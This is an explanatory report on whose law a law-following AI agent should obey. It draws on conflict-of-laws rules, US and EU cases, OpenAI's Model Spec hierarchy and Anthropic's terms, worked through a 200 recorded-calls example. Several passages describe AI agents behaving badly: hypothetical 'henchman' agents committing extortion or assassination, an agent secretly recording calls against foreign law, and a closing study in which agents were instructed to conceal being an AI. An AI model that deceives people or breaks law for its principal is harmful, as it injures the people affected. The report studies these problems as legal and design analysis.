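# Who chooses which jurisdiction's law an AI agent follows

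## Why an agent that follows the law needs to know whose law

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks on a computer for someone, such as placing calls, moving money, signing up for services, and writing and running code. A law-following AI agent is designed to refuse illegal orders and to avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones. Laws differ between countries and between US states, and a single task can involve several jurisdictions. The design therefore needs a way to decide whose law determines whether an action is illegal. That could come from the company that trained the model, the business that deploys it, the user, or a legislature.

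Few writers have addressed that choice directly, but two bodies of work are relevant to it. One is recent scholarship on law-following AI, which is mostly about whether agents should obey the law and how to make them do it. The other is conflict of laws (also called private international law), the long-established rules that determine which court hears a cross-border case and which country's law that court applies.

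### The law-following proposal

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues develop the proposal in *Law-Following AI* (Fordham Law Review, 2025). They argue that in high-stakes settings, above all government, AI agents should be loyal to their principals (the people whose instructions they carry out) only within the bounds of the law. They base this on the ordinary law of agency, under which a human employee has no duty to obey an unlawful order, and obeying one does not shield the employee from personal liability. An AI agent isn't personally liable, so this check disappears unless someone builds it into the agent's behavior. They want to avoid an "AI henchman", an agent that obeys the law only when breaking it would harm its principal more than it helps.

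A law-following agent is supposed to comply whether or not anyone is watching, so it needs to know which laws are binding. A henchman needs to know only which authorities could catch its principal and what the penalty would be, and it can ignore a strict foreign law that nobody will enforce.

Much of the earlier writing imagined engineers translating a small number of legal rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues think this is no longer necessary, because language models can already read statutes and cases as written, with some reliability, and future agents should be able to track changes in the law and consult lawyers in hard cases. They want agents that follow the law in general. This covers far more than a few coded rules, but it leaves open whose law the agent should follow. The older approach settled that question almost by accident, because an engineer who codes a traffic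 rule into a car has to pick a particular country's rule.

An earlier, informal version of O'Keefe's idea shows the gap more plainly. It defined a law-following system as one that rigorously complies with "some defined set" of rules of human origin, on the assumption that the rules apply to the AI as they would to a person. The set could vary from system to system. The definition doesn't specify who draws up the set, so an agent would satisfy it whether the rules were chosen by a parliament, a software company or a paying customer. A later analysis, *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), restates the Fordham proposal as a general obligation to comply with "the law", in the singular. This wording has the same difficulty as soon as a task crosses a border.

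### What the Fordham article says about jurisdiction

O'Keefe and colleagues address jurisdiction most directly in a footnote before two stories about lawless agents, where they assume "for ease of analysis" that every relevant act falls within the jurisdiction of the United States. In the first story, a criminal group's agent extorts most of a teenager's cryptocurrency gains. In the second, a president orders a team of military agents to assassinate an election opponent. The assumption matters little here, because practically every legal system forbids extortion and murder. It would matter much more in a story about conduct that is a crime in one place and routine in another.

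Borders come up again in the list of things that would make henchmen effective criminals, because they could work remotely and "across jurisdictional lines". That passage is about agents that are hard to police, which is a separate issue from which country's rule binds an agent that is trying to comply.

The article closes with a research agenda of ten questions, none of which is about which country's or state's law an agent should follow. The closest two are which laws should bind an agent and how an agent should judge whether an action is likely to be illegal. On the first, the article sorts laws only by importance. Refraining from murder and (for government agents) obeying the Constitution matter far more than refraining from jaywalking. On the second, one option is for the agent to predict how a court would rule. The article compares this to an "Erie guess", in which a US federal court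 predicts how a state's highest court would decide an unsettled point of state law. The comparison is a good one for legal uncertainty, but it doesn't help with jurisdiction, because a court making an Erie guess already knows which state's law applies. An agent predicting the ruling of "an appropriate court" would first have to know which court is appropriate.

Requiring agents to obey only some laws reduces the problem of choosing a jurisdiction, but much of the problem remains. O'Keefe and colleagues do not insist that agents obey every law. They care most about central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence). Countries largely agree about violence and theft, but each constitution belongs to one state, and criminal codes differ on less obvious cases.

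Their argument from legitimacy is also harder to make when an agent acts across a border. They prefer aligning agents to law over aligning them to values that a company picks, because they think that in a republic the law has more legitimacy than any other single source of values. That legitimacy comes from the people who elected the legislature, and a person in another country whom the agent phones or writes to had no vote in that election. To that person, a foreign statute and a company's values may look rather alike, since strangers made both.

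### The four parties, and two meanings of "the law"

O'Keefe and colleagues assume a single human principal for simplicity, but note that real arrangements are likely to be more complicated. Four parties matter for the choice of law.

The developer is the company that trains the model. The operator is the business or public body that deploys the model in a product or service and configures it, often through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user may never see. The user gives the agent its task. The affected person is someone who gave the agent no instructions but whom its action affects, such as the person who picks up the phone. One company can have more than one of these roles, for example when a developer sells its own agent to the public.

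The interests of an agent's operator and its user can conflict. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of an operator, a platform company, that secretly instructs its agent to favor certain sellers even when they charge the user more. The paper concludes that developers should train agents to be loyal to the principal except where an action breaks the law. That exception protects outsiders only if the law the agent follows protects them, and an operator that benefits from favoring some sellers may also benefit from a lenient legal system.

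The applicable law is the law that governs an act according to courts and legislatures, whatever anyone told the agent. The selected law is the law that the agent's design makes it treat as binding. A good design would presumably make the two coincide often, but nothing guarantees it. An agent can comply perfectly with its selected law and still do something the applicable law forbids, or refuse a task the applicable law allows. Legal theories about the status of machines do not remove this mismatch because, as *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes, agents that take consequential actions will in practice either comply with the law or violate it, however the law classifies them.

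"Jurisdiction" also has two meanings. It can mean a territory with its own laws, such as Germany or the state of Georgia, or a court's authority to hear a case. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) treats the ability to distinguish this authority from the applicable law as a prerequisite for an AI system to reason about cross-border disputes. A court in one country may decide a case under another country's law, so an agent that correctly worked out where its operator might be sued would still not know which law to obey.

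Courts normally decide which law applies after something has gone wrong and someone has sued. That timing suits people, who can take advice beforehand and argue later, but it suits an agent badly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that for AI agents the means of applying the law must operate at the time of each act and at the agents' speed. An agent about to dial a number, for example, needs to know which law applies before the call connects. The law selected for it in effect stands in for a judgment that no court has given yet and probably never will.

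### Who selects, and on what fact

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) briefly addresses the missing question of whose law to follow. The paper, to which O'Keefe contributed, surveys ways of using law to guide the design of AI systems. The approach closest to the Fordham proposal is to build systems that follow the rules that would apply to a human in the same position, whether or not those rules legally apply to the AI itself. The paper lists several design decisions that anyone building such a system has to make. Jurisdiction comes first, and the others include which areas of law to cover, how to interpret them and how much assurance of compliance to demand.

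The paper names these candidates for the place whose law should count:

- the place where the system operates, or where its servers are;
- the location of the developer, the deployer (the operator, in the terms used here) or the user;
- the location of the people whom the system's actions affect or are likely to affect.

Lawyers call a fact of this kind a connecting factor, because it ties an act to a jurisdiction. Kolt and colleagues separately ask whether legislators, courts, developers or users have the authority to determine the relevant jurisdiction, but they do not answer. This second list omits deployers, although the paper later suggests writing jurisdictional rules into system prompts, which is normally the deployer's job.

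So every design settles who has the power to select the law and which connecting factor, if any, the selection depends on, even if its makers don't notice. Suppose a developer trains its model to obey the law of wherever the user is. The developer has the power, and the factor is the user's location. If an operator in Georgia instead configures the same model to obey Georgia law, the operator has the power, and the factor is the operator's home. The operator might also name a place with no link to the task, in which case the selection depends on no connecting factor. A legislature could take the power away from both companies and choose any factor on the list.

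It is easy to confuse the question of which law an agent follows with the question of who chooses that law. A critic who says that a Californian company should not impose California's law on the world may be objecting to the choice of California, and would be content if the company had picked the affected person's law. Or the critic may be objecting to a private firm making the choice at all, in which case picking a different law would not help. Evidence that bears on one objection is often irrelevant to the other. Whoever supplies the facts can also have power over the outcome. If the law depends on the user's location and the agent believes whatever the user types, the user has a good deal of control over which law applies, even though someone else wrote the rule.

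Kolt and colleagues say the decision should rest on established principles of conflict of laws. This would bring the selected law closer to the applicable law, which is surely right, but the standard fits poorly with a list of options that each name a single location. They acknowledge that the answer also depends on where third parties are and on the nature of the decision or action. A rule that always looks to one fixed place is simpler, but it ignores these factors and will sometimes select the wrong law.

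### An example: 200 recorded calls

A telephone agent makes 200 calls and records all of them. Its developer is in California, its operator is in the US state of Georgia, and the user who gave it the task is in New York. Of the people it calls, 150 are in New York and 50 are in Germany. The four places do not share a rule on recording. The example takes the rules in this simplified form:

| Connecting factor | Place | Recording rule assumed |
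|---|---|---|
| Developer's location | California | Everyone on the call must consent |
| Operator's location | Georgia (US) | One party's consent is enough |
| User's location | New York | One party's consent is enough |
| Affected person's location, 150 calls | New York | One party's consent is enough |
| Affected person's location, 50 calls | Germany | Everyone on the call must consent |

The example assumes these rules. Anyone who plans to record real calls needs the statutes themselves, which define the conversations they protect and make exceptions. The example also assumes that the user consents to the recording and that none of the people called has agreed to it. It treats the user as a party to each call even though the agent does the talking; a court might see that differently. Each person stays in the place listed, and the agent knows where that is, which it could not learn from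 a phone number alone. The example covers only whether the recording is legal, leaving out the location of the servers, US federal law, European data-protection law and the size of any penalty.

California and Georgia have opposite rules, and they are relevant only because of the companies that built and deployed the agent. Nobody on any of the calls is in either place.

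## What existing law lets anyone choose

Suppose the operator in Georgia adds an instruction to the agent's system prompt to follow Georgia law on recording. The agent will then record all 200 calls without asking anyone. The operator has changed the selected law but not the applicable law, so German law still protects the 50 people in Germany. Courts and legislatures sometimes let private parties choose the applicable law. They allow it quite freely in contracts, rarely when someone harms a stranger, and practically never in criminal law and regulation.

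### Contracts

The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 593/2008 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), usually called Rome I, sets the rules for choosing a contract's law in every member state except Denmark. Article 3 lets the parties choose the law that governs all or part of their contract. They can change their choice later, as long as this doesn't harm the rights of third parties. If they don't choose, Article 4 sets a default, which for services is generally the law of the provider's home country.

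A Georgia operator and a German corporate customer could therefore agree on Georgia law, or for that matter on Swiss law. Their choice does not necessarily remove mandatory rules, the ones that parties cannot waive by agreement:

- Article 3(3) deals with contracts that have no real foreign element. If everything except the choice itself is in Germany, German mandatory rules still apply.
- Article 3(4) does the same for the EU as a whole. If everything else is in EU countries, choosing the law of a country outside the EU does not displace mandatory EU law.
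- Article 6 deals with consumers. A business that works in the consumer's country, or directs its activities there, may name another law in its terms, but the consumer keeps the protection of the mandatory rules at home. A website that people in that country can merely open is not enough to trigger this.
- Article 9 deals with "overriding mandatory provisions", which a country regards as crucial to its public interests, such as its political, social or economic organization. They apply whatever law governs the contract.

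Overriding provisions are a narrower group than mandatory rules in general. A court may always apply its own country's overriding provisions. It may also give effect to those of the country where the parties have to perform the contract, if those provisions make performance unlawful there. *Overriding Mandatory Provisions*, in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, explains that such rules pursue public goals rather than balance the interests of two contracting parties, so states don't let the parties avoid them by choosing another law. An export ban, for example, would achieve little if exporters could avoid it that way.

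Suppose the operator sells subscriptions to consumers in Germany under terms that name Georgia law. The clause can be valid, and Georgia law will govern much of the contract. But if German law gives consumers a right to cancel that no contract can remove, they keep that right. An agent that handled cancellations under Georgia law alone would wrongly refuse some of them.

The law should let private parties choose mainly because doing so is simple and predictable, according to Roosevelt (2025) in *The State Whose Law is Selected*. A court that applies the law the parties named has little to work out, and another court would reach the same answer. Simplicity can't be the only aim, since nobody would accept the even simpler rule of picking the state whose name comes first in the alphabet, which ignores both the states' policies and the parties' expectations. Roosevelt would therefore override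 the parties' choice when it interferes too much with an important policy of a state with a stronger claim.

He also points out that parties can choose a law only because the states concerned have adopted rules allowing it. New York and North Carolina, for example, have statutes that let parties to certain contracts choose the state's law even if the deal has no connection with the state. All these rules concern agreements, so they don't let a line in a system prompt, which is an instruction to software, affect which law applies.

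Even a valid clause binds only the people who agreed to it, and none of the 200 people called has agreed to anything. Rome I also does not cover whether an agent, in the legal sense of a representative, can bind the person it acts for. Naming a law in a contract may therefore not settle whether a deal made by software binds the software's user.

### Harm to strangers

The European Union's Rome II Regulation (2007) covers torts and other obligations that arise without a contract. Under Article 4, the law of the country where the damage occurs generally applies, wherever the person responsible was acting. If the Georgia operator's agent sends a faulty command that wrecks a machine in Munich, German law normally determines whether the operator owes compensation. Exceptions apply if both sides live in the same country, or if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country,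 for instance through an existing contract.

Article 14 of Rome II allows the parties to choose a different law, but on stricter terms than Rome I. Once the harm has happened, they may agree on any law. Before it happens, they may do so only if all of them are pursuing a commercial activity and have freely negotiated the agreement. The choice cannot prejudice third parties, and mandatory rules still apply in single-country and all-EU cases, as under Rome I. An operator therefore cannot use its terms of service to fix in advance the law for harm to a private individual, even one who accepted them. Rome II does not allow the parties to choose the law for unfair competition, restraints on competition or infringements of intellectual property.

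In environmental cases, the regulation lets only the injured party choose between the law of the place where the damage occurred and the law of the place where the event that caused it happened. This is the opposite of a design in which the operator chooses the law.

The operator's location still plays a small role. Under Article 17, a court assessing someone's conduct takes account, as a matter of fact and so far as appropriate, of the safety and conduct rules in force where and when the event that led to the claim took place. In the Munich case, the operator could argue that this event took place in Georgia and that its agent followed Georgia's safety rules. The court might then consider the operator less careless, but German law would still govern the claim.

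Rome II does not cover the recorded calls, because it excludes claims for violations of privacy. Each member state's own conflict rules decide those.

### Criminal law and regulation

Rome I and Rome II apply only to civil and commercial matters, and both exclude tax, customs and administrative law. Criminal law has no equivalent of Article 3. A criminal court ordinarily applies its own state's criminal law or none, so the accused cannot ask for a more convenient one. The court's question is whether that law reaches the act at all. International law generally recognizes five grounds on which a state may claim authority over conduct:

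- Territory: at least part of the act takes place in the state.
- Effects: the act takes place elsewhere but has substantial consequences in the state, as when foreign companies fix prices for its market.
- Nationality: the person acting is a citizen of the state, or a company formed there, wherever the act takes place. Some states also rely, more controversially, on the nationality of the victim.
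- Protection: the act threatens the state itself, as spying on it or counterfeiting its currency does.
- Universality: the crime is one that any state may punish wherever it happens, such as piracy or genocide.

None of these grounds depends on anyone's agreement, and several states can have one at once. Germany could rely on territory to regulate the 50 calls, because half of each conversation takes place there. The United States could rely on nationality to regulate the Georgia company that deployed the agent.

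A state may have a ground for regulating an act but not have used it. Many statutes don't specify where they apply, so courts have to work that out. For US federal statutes, courts begin with a presumption against extraterritoriality, which the U.S. Supreme Court (2016) restated in *RJR Nabisco v. European Community*. Under this presumption, a federal law applies only within the country unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.

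The European Community, the forerunner of today's EU, sued the tobacco company RJR Nabisco under RICO, the federal racketeering statute. It alleged that the company had taken part in a scheme to launder drug money through cigarette purchases, which harmed state-owned cigarette businesses in Europe. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday* (2026) describes the Supreme Court's two-step test. A court first looks for a clear indication that the statute applies abroad. If it finds one, the statute applies as far as Congress provided. If it finds none, the court identifies the statute's "focus", roughly what Congress was most concerned with, and asks whether the conduct relevant to that focus took place in the United States.

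The test led to different results for different parts of RICO. The statute's criminal provisions build on a list of other crimes. Some of the laws defining those crimes, such as the one against money laundering by US nationals, expressly apply abroad, so RICO's criminal provisions apply abroad to the same extent. But the Court held, by four votes to three, that RICO's right to sue for triple damages covers only injuries to business or property in the United States.

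*Abitron v. Hetronic* (2023) later narrowed the test. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, five justices held that the federal trademark statute requires some infringing conduct in the United States, so confusion among American customers is not enough. Another commentary, *RJR Nabisco and the Runaway Canon*, objects that the Court gave judges a clear structure for applying the presumption but no similar guidance on what to do once Congress has overcome it. An agent told to follow US law while acting abroad would have to resolve these questions separately for each provision.

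The EU has written explicit tests of territorial scope into two laws that matter for AI agents. One is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the handling of personal data. Under Article 3, it applies to processing in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the processing happens elsewhere. It also applies to companies with no EU establishment that handle data about people in the EU, if the processing relates to offering those people goods or services, paid or free, or to monitoring their behavior within the EU. If the agent was calling the 50 people in Germany to sell them something, its use of their data would meet the second test. If the call had some other purpose and involved no monitoring, a Georgia company without an EU establishment might fall outside the GDPR.

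The other is the EU AI Act. Article 2(1) covers providers (companies that develop AI systems or models and put them on the market) if they supply the EU market, wherever they are established. It covers deployers, the Act's word for operators, that are established or located in the EU. It also covers providers and deployers based in other countries "where the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The preamble is slightly narrower, referring to output intended for use there. A voice agent that deliberately calls people in Germany plausibly produces output for use in the EU, which would bring its Georgia operator within the Act. Which duties then apply depends on the kind of system.

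Both laws apply based on where the affected people are or where the effects occur, and a company cannot opt out of either by naming another law in its terms or system prompt.

### Calls from Atlanta to California

In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), the Supreme Court of California considered facts similar to those of the 200 calls. Staff at the Atlanta office of a national brokerage firm had allegedly recorded phone calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia's one-party rule allowed this because the broker consented, but California's rule did not. Two clients sued on behalf of a larger group, seeking an injunction against further recording and money for past recordings. The lower courts dismissed the case before trial, so the Supreme Court had to take the clients' account of the facts as true.

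California courts resolve such cases in three steps. First, they check whether the states' laws differ. If so, they ask whether each state has an interest in applying its own law, meaning that applying it to these facts would serve that law's purpose. If both states have an interest, they apply the law of the state whose policy would be harmed more if its law were not applied. Judges using this method are not supposed to decide which state has the better policy.

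The two states' laws differed, but the court rejected the brokerage's argument that California's statute did not extend to recording done in Georgia. It compared the Atlanta staff to someone who stands in Nevada and shoots a person across the border in California, and so in effect acts within California.

The clients argued that Georgia had no interest, because nobody in Georgia had lost any privacy. The court also rejected this argument, because Georgia's statute also sets rules for people acting in Georgia, and the state has an interest in protecting those who reasonably rely on them. Both states therefore had a real interest.

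At the third step, the court found that California had much more to lose. Stopping secret recording was a principal purpose of its 1967 privacy law, which its courts regularly enforced and its legislature kept extending. Many companies serve Californians from offices elsewhere, so exempting them would leave a large gap in the law and put local competitors at a disadvantage. Georgia would lose little, because none of its rules required secret recording and California's rule would affect only calls with California. Firms could still record those calls if they told clients at the start. The court saw no great practical difficulty, since staff could use caller ID or ask clients where they were.

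The claim for an injunction could therefore go ahead under California law, but the court refused damages and restitution for past calls. Courts elsewhere had reached conflicting decisions on interstate recording, so a business could reasonably have believed that the law of the state where its employees were located applied. Making it pay for those calls would have harmed Georgia's interest more than denying payment would harm California's.

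An operator that told its agent to follow Georgia law would have a weaker claim to similar leniency. The Supreme Court of California excused the firm's past reliance on Georgia law because it was unsettled which state's law applied, and the decision largely settled that for calls with California. Even so, the court gave the firm no right to continue recording. It also left open whether California could prosecute someone who records from another state.

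In the running example, the same reasoning would favor the German rule for the 50 calls to Germany and the New York rule for the other 150. California, the developer's home, would have no interest in the recordings, because nobody on the calls is there. Georgia's claim would be weaker than it was in 2006, when the brokerage's employees recorded the calls in Atlanta. Here only the company is in Georgia, and its agent may be running on servers anywhere. A German court would use German conflict rules and might reason differently, but it would have little apparent reason to stop protecting people in Germany because of a prompt written in Georgia.

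### Choosing a state or choosing between rules

Legal scholars disagree about what a court is doing in a case like this. On one view, it picks a state and then treats the dispute as if everything had happened there. On the other, it works out what rights each state's law gives the parties on the actual facts, and it needs to decide which law takes priority only if those rights conflict. Roosevelt finds the second view more useful, though he doesn't claim that either is uniquely correct. The draft of the new American restatement of conflicts law adopts the second view.

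The two views give different results when a state's law doesn't cover the facts of a case. In *Cotter v. Lyft* (2014), drivers for the ride-hailing company tried to bring a nationwide claim under California's wage laws, because their contracts all selected California law. The court refused because those laws don't cover people who work exclusively in another state, and a contract clause couldn't extend them. Roosevelt writes that applying California law to conduct outside its scope is "the same as applying no law ..."

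This is a practical problem for anyone writing instructions for an agent, because "follow California law" can fairly be read in two ways. On the reading in *Kearney*, California's recording rule covers conversations that take place at least partly in California, and none of the 200 do. An agent that applied the statute with its territorial limits would find no California rule against recording these calls and would record them all secretly. An agent that treated every call as taking place in California would tell everyone about the recording first. A developer or operator that writes this instruction presumably wants the second result and ought to say so explicitly.

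That second reading resembles what lawyers call incorporation. Parties can copy another state's rules into their contract even if that state's law doesn't apply to them. Roosevelt explains that the copied rules then bind only as contract terms. Breaking them doesn't bring any criminal penalties in the original law, and they can't override mandatory rules of the law that governs. A selected law has even less legal force, because nobody has to have agreed to it. It can still be useful, for instance when a developer copies a strict rule to protect people in places where the law is lax, but copying a lenient rule doesn't make legal anything the governing law prohibits.

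### Duties fall on people and companies

*AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that AI agents currently have no legal duties of their own, because the law imposes duties on persons and AI agents aren't persons. The duties fall on the people and companies behind the agent. Developers and operators may be liable under existing theories such as negligence, product liability and the kind of liability that employers have for their employees. A user who deliberately or carelessly uses an agent to commit a legal wrong will generally be liable as well.

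So "the law the agent should follow" is shorthand for duties that belong to other parties, and those duties need not match. The Georgia operator and the New York user may answer to different states for the same call. Kolt and colleagues describe an approach in which an agent follows the rules that would bind a human in the same position. Those rules can depend on where the human is, and nothing about the agent determines whether to place that human at the operator's office in Georgia or at the user's desk in New York.

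O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose that the law treat AI agents as "legal actors", with duties but not necessarily rights. That wouldn't settle which jurisdiction's law the agents follow. A US statute could give agents duties under US law, but other countries would still have to decide whether agents had duties under theirs.

### If a state required agents to follow its law

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggest that Congress fund government AI agents only if they are law-following, and that the government be required to prove this under a specified test before deploying them. They take no strong position on how to regulate private agents. The jurisdiction problem is fairly small for government agents, at least when they act domestically, because the same state buys them, runs them and makes the law they follow.

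A mandate for private agents would be harder to draft. Suppose a state required every private agent sold or used there to obey its law. The rule on sale would apply mainly to developers, and the rule on use mainly to operators. An operator that wrote a different law into the system prompt would violate the mandate, even if the agent did nothing else illegal.

The mandate's effect would depend on whether "its law" included that law's territorial limits. If it did, the mandate would add no new prohibitions on agents, but it would oblige companies to prevent violations in advance, where today they often only pay for them afterwards. If it didn't, the state's rules would apply outside the state. For example, an agent sold in California would have to ask for consent on a call between Georgia and New York, neither of which requires it.

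Exporting rules in this way could raise constitutional objections in the United States. In *Kearney*, the Supreme Court of California stressed that California was not trying to change how a company treats other states' residents in other states, and it cited US Supreme Court decisions that limit such attempts. An export mandate would be an attempt of that kind. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, wherever the farm is, and declined to treat state laws as almost automatically invalid because of such effects in other states. A condition on the sale of AI agents might survive on similar grounds, but the analogy is loose because the pork rule concerns how producers make a product, while the mandate would govern everything the product later does.

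Other states could pass mandates too. A developer selling one agent in several of them would have to satisfy all the mandates, build separate versions, or leave some markets. Satisfying them all is easy for recording, because an agent that tells everyone about the recording complies with both California's rule and Georgia's. A mandate in one state also would not suspend the law anywhere else. If Georgia required agents used there to follow Georgia law, and the agent secretly recorded the 50 people in Germany because Georgia law permits it, the operator would have complied with the mandate but would still be liable for the recordings under German law.

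## Designs in which the operator names the law

An operator already tells its agent what to call itself, what to sell and when to pass a conversation to a human colleague. It could add a sentence telling the agent which country's or state's law to obey. Parts of this design exist in OpenAI's rules for its models, a published experiment and a detailed proposal for legal infrastructure. Anthropic's contracts instead leave customers responsible for following whatever law applies.

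### How the design works

The full design has four steps:

1. The operator states a jurisdiction, in the system prompt or in a configuration field that the software reads.
2. The agent retrieves that jurisdiction's rules from a legal database that someone keeps up to date.
3. It compares each proposed action with those rules.
4. It goes ahead, refuses, or stops to ask a person.

In the telephone example, the operator enters Georgia as the jurisdiction. Before the first call, the agent looks up Georgia's rule and finds that the user's consent is enough. The check gives the same result for every number on the list, so the agent announces nothing on any of the 200 calls. Although it makes no mistake at any step, it breaks the German rule 50 times.

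The operator's statement can be ambiguous. "We are a Georgia company" is a fact for the agent to weigh along with others, while "apply Georgia law and no other" is an order. A configuration field labeled "jurisdiction" could mean either, so its designer has to specify which.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives no authority by default to anything that a tool returns. A statute that the agent retrieves from the database is therefore only information until the agent has an instruction to treat it as binding. This precaution makes sense because a web page or doctored database could contain text written to mislead the agent. But it means that someone has to vouch for the database, and whoever maintains it gains some power over the version of the selected law that the agent follows.

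Asking a person works only if the right person is available. The user in New York can explain what she wants but can't consent on behalf of anyone in Germany. The operator could get legal advice, but its staff may not be watching when the question comes up.

The agent can verify only some of what the operator tells it. Software labels each message with its source, so the agent can confirm that the statement came through the operator's channel. It can also check that the database covers the place named and compare the statement with country codes, postal addresses and other facts in the task. It usually can't confirm where the operator is incorporated, what licenses it holds or whether a lawyer approved the instruction. OpenAI acknowledges that a model reached through its programming interface (API) can't even determine whether there is an end user separate from the business that connected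 it.

### Where the operator's instruction ranks at OpenAI

OpenAI ranks instructions in five levels of authority, and a higher level overrides a lower one. It uses "developer" for the business that builds on its models, which this report calls the operator.

| Level | Who writes instructions at this level | In the telephone example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Model Spec and its detailed policies; no message can override them | Rules on side effects and on staying within the task |
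| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages that it adds itself | The rule on applicable laws |
| Developer | The operator; OpenAI also sets defaults that the operator can change | "Apply Georgia law to recording" |
| User | The user; OpenAI also sets defaults that the user or operator can change | "Call these 200 people" |
| Guideline | OpenAI; the context of a conversation is enough to override these | Tone of voice |

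The rule "Comply with applicable laws" is at the System level, so an operator can't override it. It requires the model to "operate within applicable legal constraints", including local law where OpenAI deploys a model locally, as long as this is consistent with the company's red lines. Under the rule as written, an operator's instruction to "apply Georgia law" can inform the model about which law applies but can't change it. If the model concluded that German law governed a call, it should follow German law whatever the operator had written.

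It is less clear how the model would reach that conclusion. OpenAI writes that legal constraints may depend on context, "such as the jurisdictions where the developer and user are located". In the example, those places are Georgia and New York, which both allow recording with one party's consent. A model that considered only these two locations would not announce the recording on any of the 200 calls, the same result as if it had obeyed the operator. The words "such as" allow the model to consider where the people called are located, but OpenAI doesn't mention this factor.

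The two connecting factors date back to the first version of the document. In OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec*, the rule was that the model "should not promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity", with a note that legality may depend on where the developer and user are. The rule's rank has changed since then. *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the February 2025 version, lists it at the Platform level, which was then the highest. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company renamed that level Root in September 2025 and placed it above System, which had previously had equal authority. By October the rule on applicable laws was at the System level. OpenAI can therefore adjust it for a particular product or country through a system message, which it can't do with a Root rule, although the document's overview still lists violating laws among the things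 that Root rules mostly prevent.

OpenAI updated the Model Spec again in December 2025 and August 2026. The release notes list no change to the rule on applicable laws in either update, but both included small edits that the notes don't list individually.

The October 2025 version also suggests recording the limits of a task in a structured form called a ScopeOfAutonomy record. The suggested fields cover the tools allowed, the latest time, the maximum cost, constraints on tools, and free text. There is no field for jurisdiction, although an operator could name one in the free text. The record would be a natural place for a legal setting because OpenAI wants any sub-agents to work under the same scope, so the setting would pass to them automatically.

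The other part forbids the model to act as a law enforcer, for instance by reporting its operator to the authorities on its own initiative. An agent that finds a proposed recording illegal should refuse to make it and take no further action. This is consistent with *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which says that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's goal and that models should follow the ranked instructions rather than pursue that goal autonomously.

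All of this describes intended behavior. OpenAI says in the same document that its production models do not yet fully reflect it.

### Local law and the promise to tell users

OpenAI also has a program, described in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), through which governments can get localized versions of its systems. The company is piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates the local curriculum, and it lists respect for local laws among the general aims of localization. A government that deploys such a system is roughly an operator, but it also makes the law that the system has to respect. OpenAI still controls the System level, so the government's requirements take effect there only if OpenAI agrees to write them in.

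OpenAI has described the limits of localization in two slightly different ways. Under the October 2025 Model Spec, localization in OpenAI's own consumer products cannot override any principle above the Guideline level, "except as it relates to legal compliance". The February 2026 post has no such exception. In it, OpenAI promises that localization will not override the Model Spec's binding rules, and adds that it may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts.

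If a country made it illegal to report a certain historical event, ChatGPT could omit the event there under the exception. But omitting it would change the substance and balance of the facts, which the post says localization cannot do. OpenAI evidently expects to omit some content, because it promises in both documents to tell users when it does. Each response has to identify the type of information removed or added and the reason, without disclosing what was removed.

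The post and the Model Spec can be reconciled, because complying with applicable law is one of the binding rules, so a change that the law requires arguably doesn't override them. This is probably what OpenAI means, since the post describes the Model Spec as the document OpenAI trains its models to follow. But someone who read only the post could reasonably expect stronger protection against local censorship than the Model Spec offers.

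Users often can't see the system prompt, so an operator could select a law without their knowledge. The promise partly addresses this, because a notice explaining why something is missing would tell users that a legal rule affected the answer, and perhaps whose rule it was. But the promise covers only content that the model omits from or adds to its responses. It doesn't require the model to tell people outside the conversation which law it is following, even though their privacy depends on that law in the telephone example.

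### What Anthropic's customers promise

Anthropic's contract terms make customers answerable for the law but don't specify which law the model must follow. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover users who direct the company's model, Claude, to take actions such as manipulating software, processing data and interacting with other systems. These users warrant, or contractually promise, that doing so won't violate "any laws or regulations applicable to those Inputs or Actions", so they take the legal risk of being wrong.

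The clause names no jurisdiction. If an individual in New York used Claude directly to record people in Germany, the warranty would cover German law to the extent that it applied. The contract is right to cover the applicable law, but an ordinary consumer has to identify that law. Few people who ask Claude to make 200 phone calls will first look up the recording rules abroad.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses, require Anthropic to comply with the laws that apply to providing the service and the customer to comply with those that apply to using it. The customer warrants that it has the rights and permissions needed to submit its inputs. Unlike the consumer terms, these terms contain no express warranty that the actions the customer directs are lawful. The practical difference may be small, because a business that uses Claude illegally still breaches its duty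 to comply, and Anthropic may suspend its access. The customer must also defend Anthropic against outsiders' claims related to the customer's inputs, with exceptions such as claims that arise from Anthropic's own violations of law.

Under the commercial terms, Irish law governs the contract for customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and California law governs it for everyone else. The Georgia operator would therefore have a California-law contract with Anthropic. The governing-law clause determines how a court or arbitrator reads the contract. It doesn't require Claude to apply California's recording rule, just as an Irish-law contract wouldn't require a German customer's agent to follow Irish rules on phone calls. The terms also prohibit exports that US or other applicable law forbids, and dealings with people and countries under US sanctions.

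### A test with European law

Writing the right law into a prompt helps only if the model obeys it. In *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* (2026), the Aithos Foundation, which studies how AI systems make decisions, tested something close to the four-step design. Models worked in simulated businesses where they could send emails, manage customer records, browse the web and make phone calls. Each of ten scenarios gave the agent instructions that might ordinarily be fine but here required it to break the EU AI Act or the GDPR. In one, an executive's assistant had to book a dental appointment while hiding from the receptionist that it was an AI. AI judges read the full record of each run and decided whether the agent had taken a prohibited action. Aithos checked the legal results with a compliance lawyer and corrected the judges' errors.

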